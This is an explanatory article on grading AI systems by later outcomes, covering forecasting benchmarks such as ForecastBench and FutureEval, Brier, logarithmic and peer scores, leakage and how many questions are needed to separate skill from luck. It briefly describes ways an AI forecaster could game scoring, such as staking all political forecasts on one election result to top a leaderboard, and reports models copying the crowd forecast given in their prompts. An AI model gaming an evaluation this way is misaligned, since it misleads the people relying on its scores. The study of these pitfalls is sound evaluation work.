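# Later events as ground truth for evaluating AI: forecasts, experiments, merged code and paid work

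## What does it mean to grade an AI by what happens later?

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it tasks and comparing its answers with *ground truth*, the answers accepted as correct for the purpose of the test. Ground truth is easy to get for a sum in arithmetic. For a forecast of next year's inflation, a plan for making a new compound or a change to a large computer program, nobody may know the right answer when the system responds. The evaluator can then wait until the statistics office publishes the inflation figure, a laboratory tries the plan, or the program's maintainers accept or reject the change. The evaluator then compares the system's answer with the *outcome*, meaning what happened after the system answered.

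Grading by what happens later is much older than AI. According to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), meteorologists had already argued for more than half a century over how to score a forecast against the weather that followed. More recently, the method has been used to evaluate large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code and draft research reports. Some of their work is now hard for anyone to check.

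### Where ground truth runs short

A highly capable system can still be easy to score. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of Go, where the rules determine the winner, and Atari games, which produce a score automatically. Scoring becomes difficult when someone has to supply the right answers, because that person has to know them.

Benchmark scores can mislead when the answer keys or the grading are unreliable. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a way of scoring them). On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and examinations, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 supposed errors to a faulty question, a faulty answer key or the grader. One automatic grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6)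 because the key gave the equal quantity √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions experts wrote specially, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the corrected set keeps only 116 of 202 questions. The physicists also reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt, so they could find undeserved failures but hardly any undeserved passes. Even allowing generously for this, much of the model's apparent weakness came from the answer key and the marking.

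Those questions had short, definite answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied long research reports that AI systems write from online sources. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on the specialists' own research questions, and hid among them claims whose status was already known, most with a planted error. The specialists knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests, and they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In a second setup, an AI verifier that disagreed with a claim's current label had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. This suggests that people can judge disputes they could not have settled alone if they are given the right evidence.

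An easier substitute is to have another language model grade the output. A *judge*, human or machine, scores an output by its own assessment instead of waiting for an outcome. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known faults of model judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and to the position in which an answer appears. It adds that most evaluations either treat the verdicts as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer on queries where it had needed a user's feedback to repair a spoiled answer than on queries where it could repair one unaided.

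A checker does not always need to be stronger than the system it checks. In the experiments of *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from a different family detected errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as well as a much stronger one did. On open trivia questions the stronger checker did better, presumably because it knew things that the other model did not.

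The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes as supplying accurate supervision in training when people may no longer be able to verify a model's outputs efficiently. Researchers have proposed several remedies, such as having two models debate in front of a weaker verifier, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Another approach is to check a model's answers for contradictions instead of correctness. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse and then better, although a record can never get worse. A model with false but consistent beliefs would pass such a check. Fluri and his co-authors counted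 forecasting among the tasks where correctness is hard to evaluate. That is true on the day of the forecast, but anyone can look up the answer later.

### What an outcome supplies

The main attraction of using outcomes as ground truth is that whoever establishes them needs only later information and the ability to read it. A clerk who could not have predicted an election can still read the official count. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lightning Rod Labs, contrasts this with using a model as a judge, which sees the same information as the system it grades and whose biases pass into the score. In the paper, a language model also establishes the answers, but it does so by reading news from after the event, and it never sees the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise to the scores without rewarding a forecaster for pleasing it.

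Every test of this kind has three steps. The evaluator records the system's final answer, waits for *resolution*, the moment and procedure by which the question receives its official answer, and then scores the recorded answer against the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard for evaluating forecasters in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The answer must be recorded before the outcome is known, because a forecast that could still be changed afterward would not show foresight. A test in which every recorded answer precedes the outcome is called a *live evaluation*.

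Outcomes fall into three kinds. Some are events that nobody in the test controls, such as an election, a price or a month's inflation. Others are physical measurements, as when a laboratory makes a compound that a model proposed and tests whether it binds to its target. The rest are human decisions about the work, such as whether a client pays for a report, or whether the maintainers of a software project merge a pull request (a proposed change to its code) or close it.

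Even a measurement depends on human judgement, because somebody has to choose what to measure. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth, and give an example from Mars. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. When they assigned the same pixels to 5 broader types, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on the purpose, such as choosing where to land a rover. The evaluator should therefore fix the categories, the instrument and the threshold before the system answers, since a later choice could favour one answer over another.

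Decisions to merge code or pay for work are a harder case because they involve people judging the AI's output. Turtel and colleagues count elections and court rulings as outcomes independent of the model. People decide those too, but they aren't evaluating a forecast when they do. A maintainer who merges a pull request is evaluating the AI's work, and she can miss a subtle bug for the same reason that the specialists in the *DeepFact* study missed planted errors. She will have to live with the code, and a client spends his own money, so both are more likely than a hired grader to take care, but this doesn't make them better able to spot errors.

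### Scoring a probability

If the answer is a single claim, the evaluator checks whether it matched the outcome. Most forecasts are more informative because they state a probability, and the score has to measure how good that probability was, given that the event either happened or did not.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a regularly updated test of forecasting systems that uses automatically generated questions. One is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by the resolution date. This leaves little to dispute later, because the threshold and date are explicit and the count comes from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests around the world. If ACLED recorded 40 protests this month (a made-up figure), the later count would have to reach 44 for the answer to be yes. Another sample question, whether core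 inflation will be above 3% next month, is harder to resolve cleanly because it doesn't specify whether the 3% is measured over a month or a year, or whether to use the first published figure or a revised one. Karger and colleagues resolve questions of this type to the latest available data, so a revision can change the answer.

Suppose that the system says 0.7 for Niger. On the resolution date the evaluator reads the count and writes 1 if it reached the threshold and 0 if it did not. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and that number. If protests rose enough, the system scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if they did not, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average of these squares over all questions is the *Brier score*. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 1 is the result of being certain and wrong every time. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. That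 last figure is a useful reference point: on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Turtel and colleagues measured a score of 0.247 for the language model Qwen3-32B, hardly better than a shrug, and 0.179 after they had trained it on the outcomes of other questions. (Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so older scores run from 0 to 2 and come out twice as large.)

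Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, and his complaint was that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system instead of saying what they expected. A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation: the forecaster's expected score is best when she states her true belief. One line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. If the event has true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

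p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, her expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't change the first term, and she can bring the second to zero only by stating p. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls the first term the entropy of the event and the second the divergence of the forecast from the truth. When p is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, and stating either 0.9 or 0.5 adds 0.04.

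Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If the penalty were the plain distance, a forecaster who believed an event had a 0.7 probability would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for saying she was certain it would happen, so she would learn to claim certainty.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state honest probabilities, but a developer may care more about coming first. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could pick one winner of a coming election and make all its political forecasts as if that result were certain. Half the time it would do terribly, but half the time it might top the table, ahead of a competitor that stated honest probabilities. Proper rules also differ in how they treat errors. The logarithmic score, which Turtel and colleagues used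 for training, penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Accuracy is how close her probabilities come to the outcomes, which the Brier score measures (lower is better). Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, and her Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the others, and it rains at those rates. He is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09 because his forecasts are more concentrated, a property that *Strictly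 Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls sharpness. A third forecaster picks out the same days as the second but says 60% and 40%. She is poorly calibrated, since it rains on 90% of her "60%" days, but her score of 0.18 is still better than the first forecaster's.

Brier score and calibration error can also move in opposite directions on real data. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen model instead of a single forecast, its Brier score on the Metaculus questions improved slightly, from 0.247 to 0.239, but its calibration error worsened from 0.218 to 0.229. Differences this small on 293 questions may be due to chance.

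### Delay, noise and leakage

The most obvious drawback of grading an AI by later events is delay. Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts on horizons from seven days to ten years, and a developer who wants to know this week whether a new model is better than the last can do little with an answer that arrives in 2036.

Scores are noisy. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability p gets an average penalty of p(1 − p), and on any single question luck can outweigh skill. If the true chance of more protests in Niger is 0.7, then three times in ten they won't happen, and a system that said 0.7 will get a penalty of 0.49 while a badly mistaken one that said 0.3 will get only 0.09. Errors in resolving questions add to the noise. Averaging over many questions reduces it, though it can take a great many to tell two close forecasters apart.

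To avoid the delay, researchers often use *backtesting*: they ask about events that have already happened and tell the system to use only what was known at some earlier date, the *as-of date*. They can then score the answers immediately. Backtests are vulnerable to *leakage*, in which information about the outcome reaches the system before it answers, through its training data, a search engine or the choice of question. Leakage can make a system appear to predict an outcome that it already had information about. Live evaluation, which asks about events that have not happened yet, prevents this, but researchers must wait for the outcomes and the scores are just as noisy.

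## How do live forecasting benchmarks work?

The organizers of a live forecasting benchmark keep collecting questions that nobody can answer yet, and they update a public ranking as the outcomes arrive. The main benchmarks differ in who writes the questions, what an AI system may see before it answers, and how the organizers compare systems that answered different questions.

### Where ForecastBench gets its questions

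The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the source of the earlier question about protests in Niger. Half of the questions in each round are "market" questions, which the institute takes from four forecasting websites: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Others combine the probabilities that their members state. Both methods produce a *crowd forecast*.

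The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with public data, such as ACLED's conflict counts, economic statistics from the FRED database, share prices from Yahoo! Finance and facts from Wikipedia.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give examples from the round of September 28, 2025. The market questions included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September. One dataset question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period in the preceding year. Another was whether Wikipedia would still list the swimmer Summer McIntosh as holding a certain world record a month later.

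Templates make it easy to produce many questions. When Karger and colleagues built the first version in 2024, their question bank held 4,375 dataset questions and 2,060 market questions, and each dataset question could yield forecasts for eight different dates. They also paired questions and asked for the probability of every combination, such as a record high for the S&P 500 share index together with a recession. A system that treats the two events as unrelated will do badly on the pair even if it forecasts each one well.

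The drawback is a lack of variety. ACLED alone supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions, which is why Karger and colleagues drew equal numbers from each source. Developers also know the templates and can build tools for them, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. The point is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by *superforecasters*, people selected for their unusually accurate past predictions.

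Market questions cover one-off events that no template would produce. Karger and colleagues favour heavily traded questions, which tend to be better written. But some market questions could be settled from a database. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives the example of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which ForecastBench counts as a market question. The two labels show where a question came from, but are only a rough guide to the kind of thinking it takes.

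### A round, and three leaderboards

A new round starts every two weeks. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the institute draws 250 questions of each type ten days before forecasts are due. It publishes them at midnight Greenwich time at the start of the due date, and teams must submit by the end of that day. This leaves teams little time to game the test, and so many questions are impractical for their staff to answer by hand.

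After that, a program checks every night for new data and resolutions. It compares dataset forecasts with the latest published figures. Market questions get a final score only when the platform resolves them, which could take years for the Mars question. In the 2024 design, Karger and colleagues therefore gave unresolved market questions a provisional score against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a system forecast 10% for Mars and the crowd forecast 4%, the provisional penalty was (0.10 − 0.04)² = 0.0036. The final penalty would be 0.01 if nobody landed and 0.81 if somebody did. Crowd forecasts usually move toward the truth as the date approaches, so the provisional score is a fair estimate. However, it penalizes a system that has noticed something the crowd missed, until the outcome is known.

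The forecasts feed three leaderboards:

- The baseline leaderboard is for models on their own. The institute gives each model a simple prompt, without search tools or market prices.
- The tournament leaderboard is for complete systems. Developers may add web search, extra training or several models working together, and the prompts for market questions include the crowd forecast from the day the institute drew the questions.
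- The preliminary leaderboard ranks new entries on dataset questions alone, while they wait 50 days for a place in the tournament ranking.

Good Judgment objects that the preliminary board leaves out the questions on which human forecasters had their widest lead. Commentators have sometimes cited the board as if it covered all the questions.

The overall score is the simple average of a system's market score and its dataset score, regardless of how many questions of each type have resolved, so a few questions can have a large influence. Dominus (2026) counted 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions for the superforecasters by August 2026 in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public files. Each market question therefore counted about nine times as much as a dataset question.

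### Adjusting for difficulty

Two systems that enter a year apart answer different questions, and a plain Brier score would favour whichever got the easier ones. Since October 2025 the institute has corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the question's difficulty from each score.

For market questions on the tournament board, the difficulty estimate is the squared error of the crowd forecast. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, system A gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. The crowd's error is 0.0025 and A's is 0.01, so A did slightly worse than the crowd, with an adjusted score of +0.0075. On another question, the crowd gives an event a 60% chance, system B gives it 50%, and it doesn't happen either. The crowd's error is 0.36 and B's is 0.25, so B did much better than the crowd, with an adjusted score of −0.11. A would rank far ahead of B on plain Brier scores, but only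 because its question was easier.

Dataset questions have no crowd forecast. For these, the institute uses a *two-way fixed effects model*, which treats each score as the sum of two unknown numbers, one for the forecaster and one for the question:

score of forecaster i on question j ≈ aᵢ + gⱼ.

Here gⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the recorded scores. Suppose A's scores are 0.10 lower than B's on the questions both answered, and only B answered another question, scoring 0.30. Under the model, A would have scored about 0.20 on it.

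This only works if chains of shared questions connect the forecasters. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, who had answered theirs in July 2024. The two can be compared only through other models, and the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

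Subtracting the crowd's whole error is fair only if every forecaster's error rises as much as the crowd's on hard questions. Across 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus found that the average forecaster's error rose only about two thirds as much. A system that happened to get questions on which the crowd did badly would therefore look somewhat better than it was. Dominus estimated that the superforecasters' mix of questions had shifted their score by a negligible 0.0006.

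### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute changed how it reports these results. Few readers can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is impressive, since its units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed taking the square root and reversing the scale:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight gets an index of 100%, and always answering 50% gets 50%. The training on outcomes described earlier raised the Qwen model's index from 50.3% to 57.7%. The index differs from the share of questions a forecaster got right, because someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the correct side every time but gets an index of 51%.

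Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the new index was a proper scoring rule, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. With a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards overstated certainty. The problem shrinks quickly with more questions. In their simulation of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best strategy was already very close to reporting 70%. The index takes the square root only after averaging a system's Brier scores, so it ranks systems in the same order as the Brier score.

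The index can also change when the forecasts haven't. Adjusted scores can be negative, as system B's was, so the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions before taking the square root. For the superforecasters, Dominus gives an adjusted market score of −0.0173 and an average difficulty of 0.0769, which add up to 0.0596 and give an index of 75.6. In April 2026 the same forecasts had an index of 80.3, because the average market question was easier then. The published figures are therefore useful for comparing entries on the same day but misleading for tracking one entry over time.

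### What happens when the prompt contains the crowd's answer

Showing systems the crowd forecast is realistic, since anyone making a real forecast could look it up, but it makes the market score hard to interpret. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the crowd forecast. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of that value. In October 2025, the model had the best score of any language model on the market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

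Dominus calculated that a system that copied every crowd forecast would have had a market index of about 70.9 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below that level. The institute runs its own baseline models both with and without the crowd forecast. Their median index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the score for copying the forecast exactly.

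Of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the crowd forecast, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. For half of the market questions, the crowd forecast was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement. A high market score on the tournament board mostly shows that a system didn't worsen a good forecast it already had. Dominus notes that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a system could reach the same number on its own.

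Models on the baseline board don't see the crowd forecast, so that board measures more directly what a model knows and how well it reasons. It also understates what a model could do with today's news. Bastani and colleagues expect the distinction between the boards to weaken as models learn to search for relevant markets without being told to, and the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board.

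As of July 2026, a system from Cassi AI was the top AI entry in the tournament ranking, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute considered it and a few others statistically indistinguishable from the 2024 superforecasters. The institute planned a new round for the fall of 2026 with superforecasters, updated dataset questions and, for the first time, questions with answers other than yes or no.

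### FutureEval and the peer score

Metaculus, one of the four platforms that supply ForecastBench, launched its own benchmark, FutureEval, in February 2026. FutureEval has three parts (Metaculus, 2026). For the model leaderboard, Metaculus runs major AI models with a standard prompt on most of its open questions. In the bot tournaments, developers enter complete forecasting systems and compete for $175,000 a year in prizes. The human baselines are the combined forecast of the Metaculus community and the forecasts of selected experts, whom Metaculus calls Pros. At launch, the Pros were still ahead of the AI systems.

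In the tournament on events between January and May 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions at about the same time. Bots and Pros can therefore be compared directly, without a chain of other models to connect them. However, people have to write the questions and Pros have to answer them every season, which limits the number of questions and Pros.

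Metaculus ranks tournament entries by *peer score*, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The peer score is the average difference between that score and the other forecasters' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100.

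Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, and it happens. Their logarithmic scores are −0.22, −0.69 and −1.61. The first forecaster beat the other two by 0.47 and 1.39, an average of 0.93. Multiplying that by 100 gives a peer score of +93.

| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +93 | −115 |
| 50% | +22 | +22 |
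| 20% | −115 | +93 |

Each column sums to zero because every point one forecaster gains on another is a point the other loses. The 50% forecaster gains 22 points in both cases because her two rivals' forecasts are far apart and one of them is always badly wrong.

The peer score corrects for difficulty without a separate estimate of it, since a surprising outcome lowers the logarithmic score of everyone who answered. Like the logarithmic score, it rewards honest forecasts, because a forecaster can't change what the others said. But it depends heavily on who else takes part. If the other two had said 90% and 95% instead, the forecaster who said 80% would have received about −14 when the event happened. A bot whose skill stays the same from one season to the next will score lower as its competitors improve. Metaculus therefore uses a separate score for its model leaderboard, also based on logarithmic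 scores, in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scores zero.

To rank entrants in a tournament, Metaculus adds up each one's peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero and giving less weight to closely related questions. It then divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total, so a bot with 2,000 points earns four times as much as one with 1,000. This system encourages developers to answer every question. Squaring also restores some of the incentive to gamble that proper scoring rules are meant to remove, though Metaculus argues that in a large tournament the effect is negligible for the top quarter of entrants.

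In June 2026, the highest figure on Metaculus' model leaderboard page, *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, was 36.00, and the next was 22.38. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* identifies the 36 as the score of the top Pros.

### Yes-or-no questions and numbers

FutureEval includes questions with numerical answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. The forecaster submits a probability curve over the possible values, and the score depends on the curve's height at the actual value. ForecastBench has so far had only yes-or-no questions, which capture much less of what a forecaster expects. If the question were whether Tesla would deliver more than 300,000 vehicles, a system that expected 350,000 and one that expected 600,000 would both confidently say yes, and their scores wouldn't show which estimate was closer.

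Bots can also lose points on numerical questions for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because the bot mixed up its units. Yes-or-no questions are simpler to answer and score, so they are a reasonable starting point for a benchmark meant to compare many models at low cost.

### Shared evidence or independent search

Prophet Arena and FutureX, two other live benchmarks, differ in how models get their information. Prophet Arena uses events from prediction markets, on subjects that include politics, economics, entertainment and science (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-SoccerArena*). Its organizers collect news and market prices for each event and give every model the same material, so if one model forecasts better than another, it must have used the evidence better. The market's settlement provides the outcome.

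FutureX instead tests *agents*, systems that can search the web and use other tools by themselves. It adds questions daily and automatically collects both the questions and the answers. Testing agents is closer to how people would use a forecasting system, but a good score could come from a better model, a better search engine or both.

A benchmark can also test the same models with and without web search. Schröder and colleagues did this with seven models, which forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup at several times before kickoff. The prompts gave only basic facts such as the teams, venue and starting time, so a model without search had to rely on what it had learned in training. Searching improved the Brier score by only 0.023. Football results involve a lot of luck, and the favourites are usually well known long before a match, so search might help more with politics,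 where the news changes faster.

Developers get better forecasts by building a whole system around a model. In the fall 2025 bot tournament, the top five bots with extra research and checking steps beat simple versions by 5 to 11 peer points per question. A leaderboard of complete systems is therefore more useful for finding the best available forecasts, while a leaderboard of models with a fixed prompt is better for tracking the progress of the models themselves.

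### Disputed and cancelled questions

Some questions never get a clear answer, even when professionals wrote them, so the rules above don't cover every case. An event can only partly happen, the promised data may never appear, or the question may depend on an assumption that turns out to be false.

The easiest way to prevent disputes over how a question resolves is to word it carefully. Metaculus contrasts "When will the United States collapse?", which forecasters could argue about indefinitely, with a question about the country's score in a particular annual report on freedom. Schröder and colleagues register the rule for resolving each match before they collect any forecasts. They define the result as the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, so a knockout match that ends in a penalty shootout counts as a draw, and the models give a separate probability for which team will advance.

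When a question's wording doesn't clearly settle the outcome, Metaculus can resolve it as ambiguous or annul it, and nobody is scored on it. This is fair to forecasters, but it changes the test, because the questions most likely to be dropped are close calls in which the event almost happened. The remaining questions may be somewhat easier than the original set.

Questions can also end early. A question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. A forecaster could exploit this by giving a probability near 100% at the start, when the only possible resolution is "yes", and lowering it toward the end. Metaculus prevents this by averaging a forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life and counting any days after an early resolution as zero.

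ForecastBench uses a language model to remove poor questions before a round and drops invalid ones from its question bank. For market questions, it relies on the platform's resolution, so it repeats any mistakes the platform makes.

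## How many outcomes does it take to tell skill from luck?

A leaderboard ranks its entries even when they differ only by luck. To judge whether a gap between two forecasters reflects skill, an evaluator has to estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce. That depends mostly on how many independent outcomes the scores are based on, which can be far fewer than the number of questions.

### The error that no forecaster can avoid

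Even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability p can expect a squared error of p(1 − p). This minimum is called the *irreducible error*. Suppose every event in a set of questions has a true probability of 0.7, and forecaster A always says 0.7 while forecaster B always says 0.6. B is wrong about the probability but still scores better on the three questions in ten where the event doesn't happen.

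Over many questions, A's Brier score settles at 0.21 and B's at 0.22. The floor is 0.21, so it accounts for all of A's score and nearly all of B's. Forecasters with the same information can't expect to score below that floor, but one who learns something new about an event will, on average, face a probability closer to 0 or 1 and therefore a lower floor.

The floor also depends on the questions. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but gives every coin toss a 50% chance scores 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only that the rare events happen 5% of the time but cuts the error on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher.

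Nobody knows p for real events, so nobody knows the floor either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six language models, without web search, for probabilities on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the questions that resolved after June 2025, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. The small improvement could mean that the models knew little, or that the questions were close to unpredictable. A comparison with market prices would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

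### How many questions a small gap requires

Comparing A and B means subtracting A's squared error from B's on every question. The difference is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 when the event happens and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 when it doesn't. The average difference is 0.01 in A's favour, but the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times as large.

Researchers usually plan a study to meet two standards. If there is no real difference, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For a normal distribution, these standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of questions needed is

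n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

It takes many outcomes to tell whether events happen 70% or 60% of the time. A, who forecasts 70%, finishes ahead of B, who forecasts 60%, only if more than 65% of the events happen, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the true rate is 70%, B is still ahead 35% of the time after 10 questions and about 12% of the time after 100. For comparison, Dominus counted 578 resolved questions for ForecastBench's superforecasters by August 2026, including both market and dataset questions.

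If B had said 0.5, about 165 questions would be enough. If B had said 0.65, it would take about 2,640.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a live benchmark that compares AI forecasts with market prices, estimates that detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 resolved questions, and 0.01 about four times as many. In the example of A and B, halving the advantage from 0.02 to 0.01 only doubles the requirement, from 330 to 660, because the two forecasts also move closer together and their scores differ less on each question. The requirement quadruples when two forecasters disagree as much as before but the better one's disagreements improve its score less reliably. Real cases probably fall between the two.

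### Why both forecasters should answer the same questions

The figure of 660 assumes that A and B answer the same questions. If they answered different questions of the same kind, each would need about 3,300. A's score varies widely with the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.18 per question, but a surprising outcome usually hurts B's score too. Subtracting one score from the other on each question cancels much of this shared bad luck, whereas with separate questions the variances of the two scores add up.

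The noise in a single forecaster's average score is often much larger than the differences people care about. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a mean Brier score of 0.157 for expert forecasters on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.19. Their median score was only 0.02, so a minority of bad misses accounted for most of the average, and a few more or fewer would have changed it noticeably. On a second set of 41 questions, the standard error was 0.031.

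Pairing can detect a difference that is hard to see in separate averages. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193) and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). These intervals overlap, and two independent averages this noisy would differ by 0.009 quite often. But when Li and colleagues compared the models question by question, the interval for the difference excluded zero, in favour of the older model. Pairing helps here because models tend to miss the same events. Across all six models, the squared errors on a given event had an average correlation of 0.62.

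*AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the same method can detect a forecaster that is always one percentage point closer to the truth. But resampling the questions doesn't capture how a language model's probability may change when it is asked the same question again.

Pairing is just as useful on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. The number required is easy to miscalculate. An evaluator needs 1,028 questions to distinguish a model with 65% accuracy from one with 60% when their answers have a correlation of 0.3. Three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala examined lead to 515 if the user makes the obvious adjustment for pairing.

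Kotawala also shows why a barely significant result is fragile. On one benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points, just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049). An 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would require about twice as many questions. Even if the true gap were exactly as measured, a repeat with the same number of new questions would reach significance only about half the time.

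### Questions that share a cause

Forecasting questions often aren't separate pieces of evidence, though the calculation so far has treated them that way. One election result can settle questions about tariffs, student loans and the next head of a government agency, and a forecaster who misjudged the election will tend to do badly on all of them.

The standard correction is the *design effect*. If questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of r, the evaluator has to multiply the number of questions by

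1 + (m − 1)r.

With clusters of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the number of questions needed for A and B rises by a factor of 2.8, from 660 to about 1,850.

Adding more questions on the same topic soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions, a thousand questions about one election provide about as much information as five independent questions. Templates that generate hundreds of similar questions are therefore an easy way to make a benchmark look large, but questions on new topics add much more evidence.

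Correlation affects ordinary benchmarks too. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala looked at the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the benchmark's top ten. The test was too small to detect four of those gaps reliably when he treated the questions as independent, and six when he allowed for correlation within subjects. Li and colleagues resampled individual markets in their Claude comparison, so the confidence intervals in that comparison are too narrow if many of those markets moved together.

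### Thirty ventures and 870 comparisons

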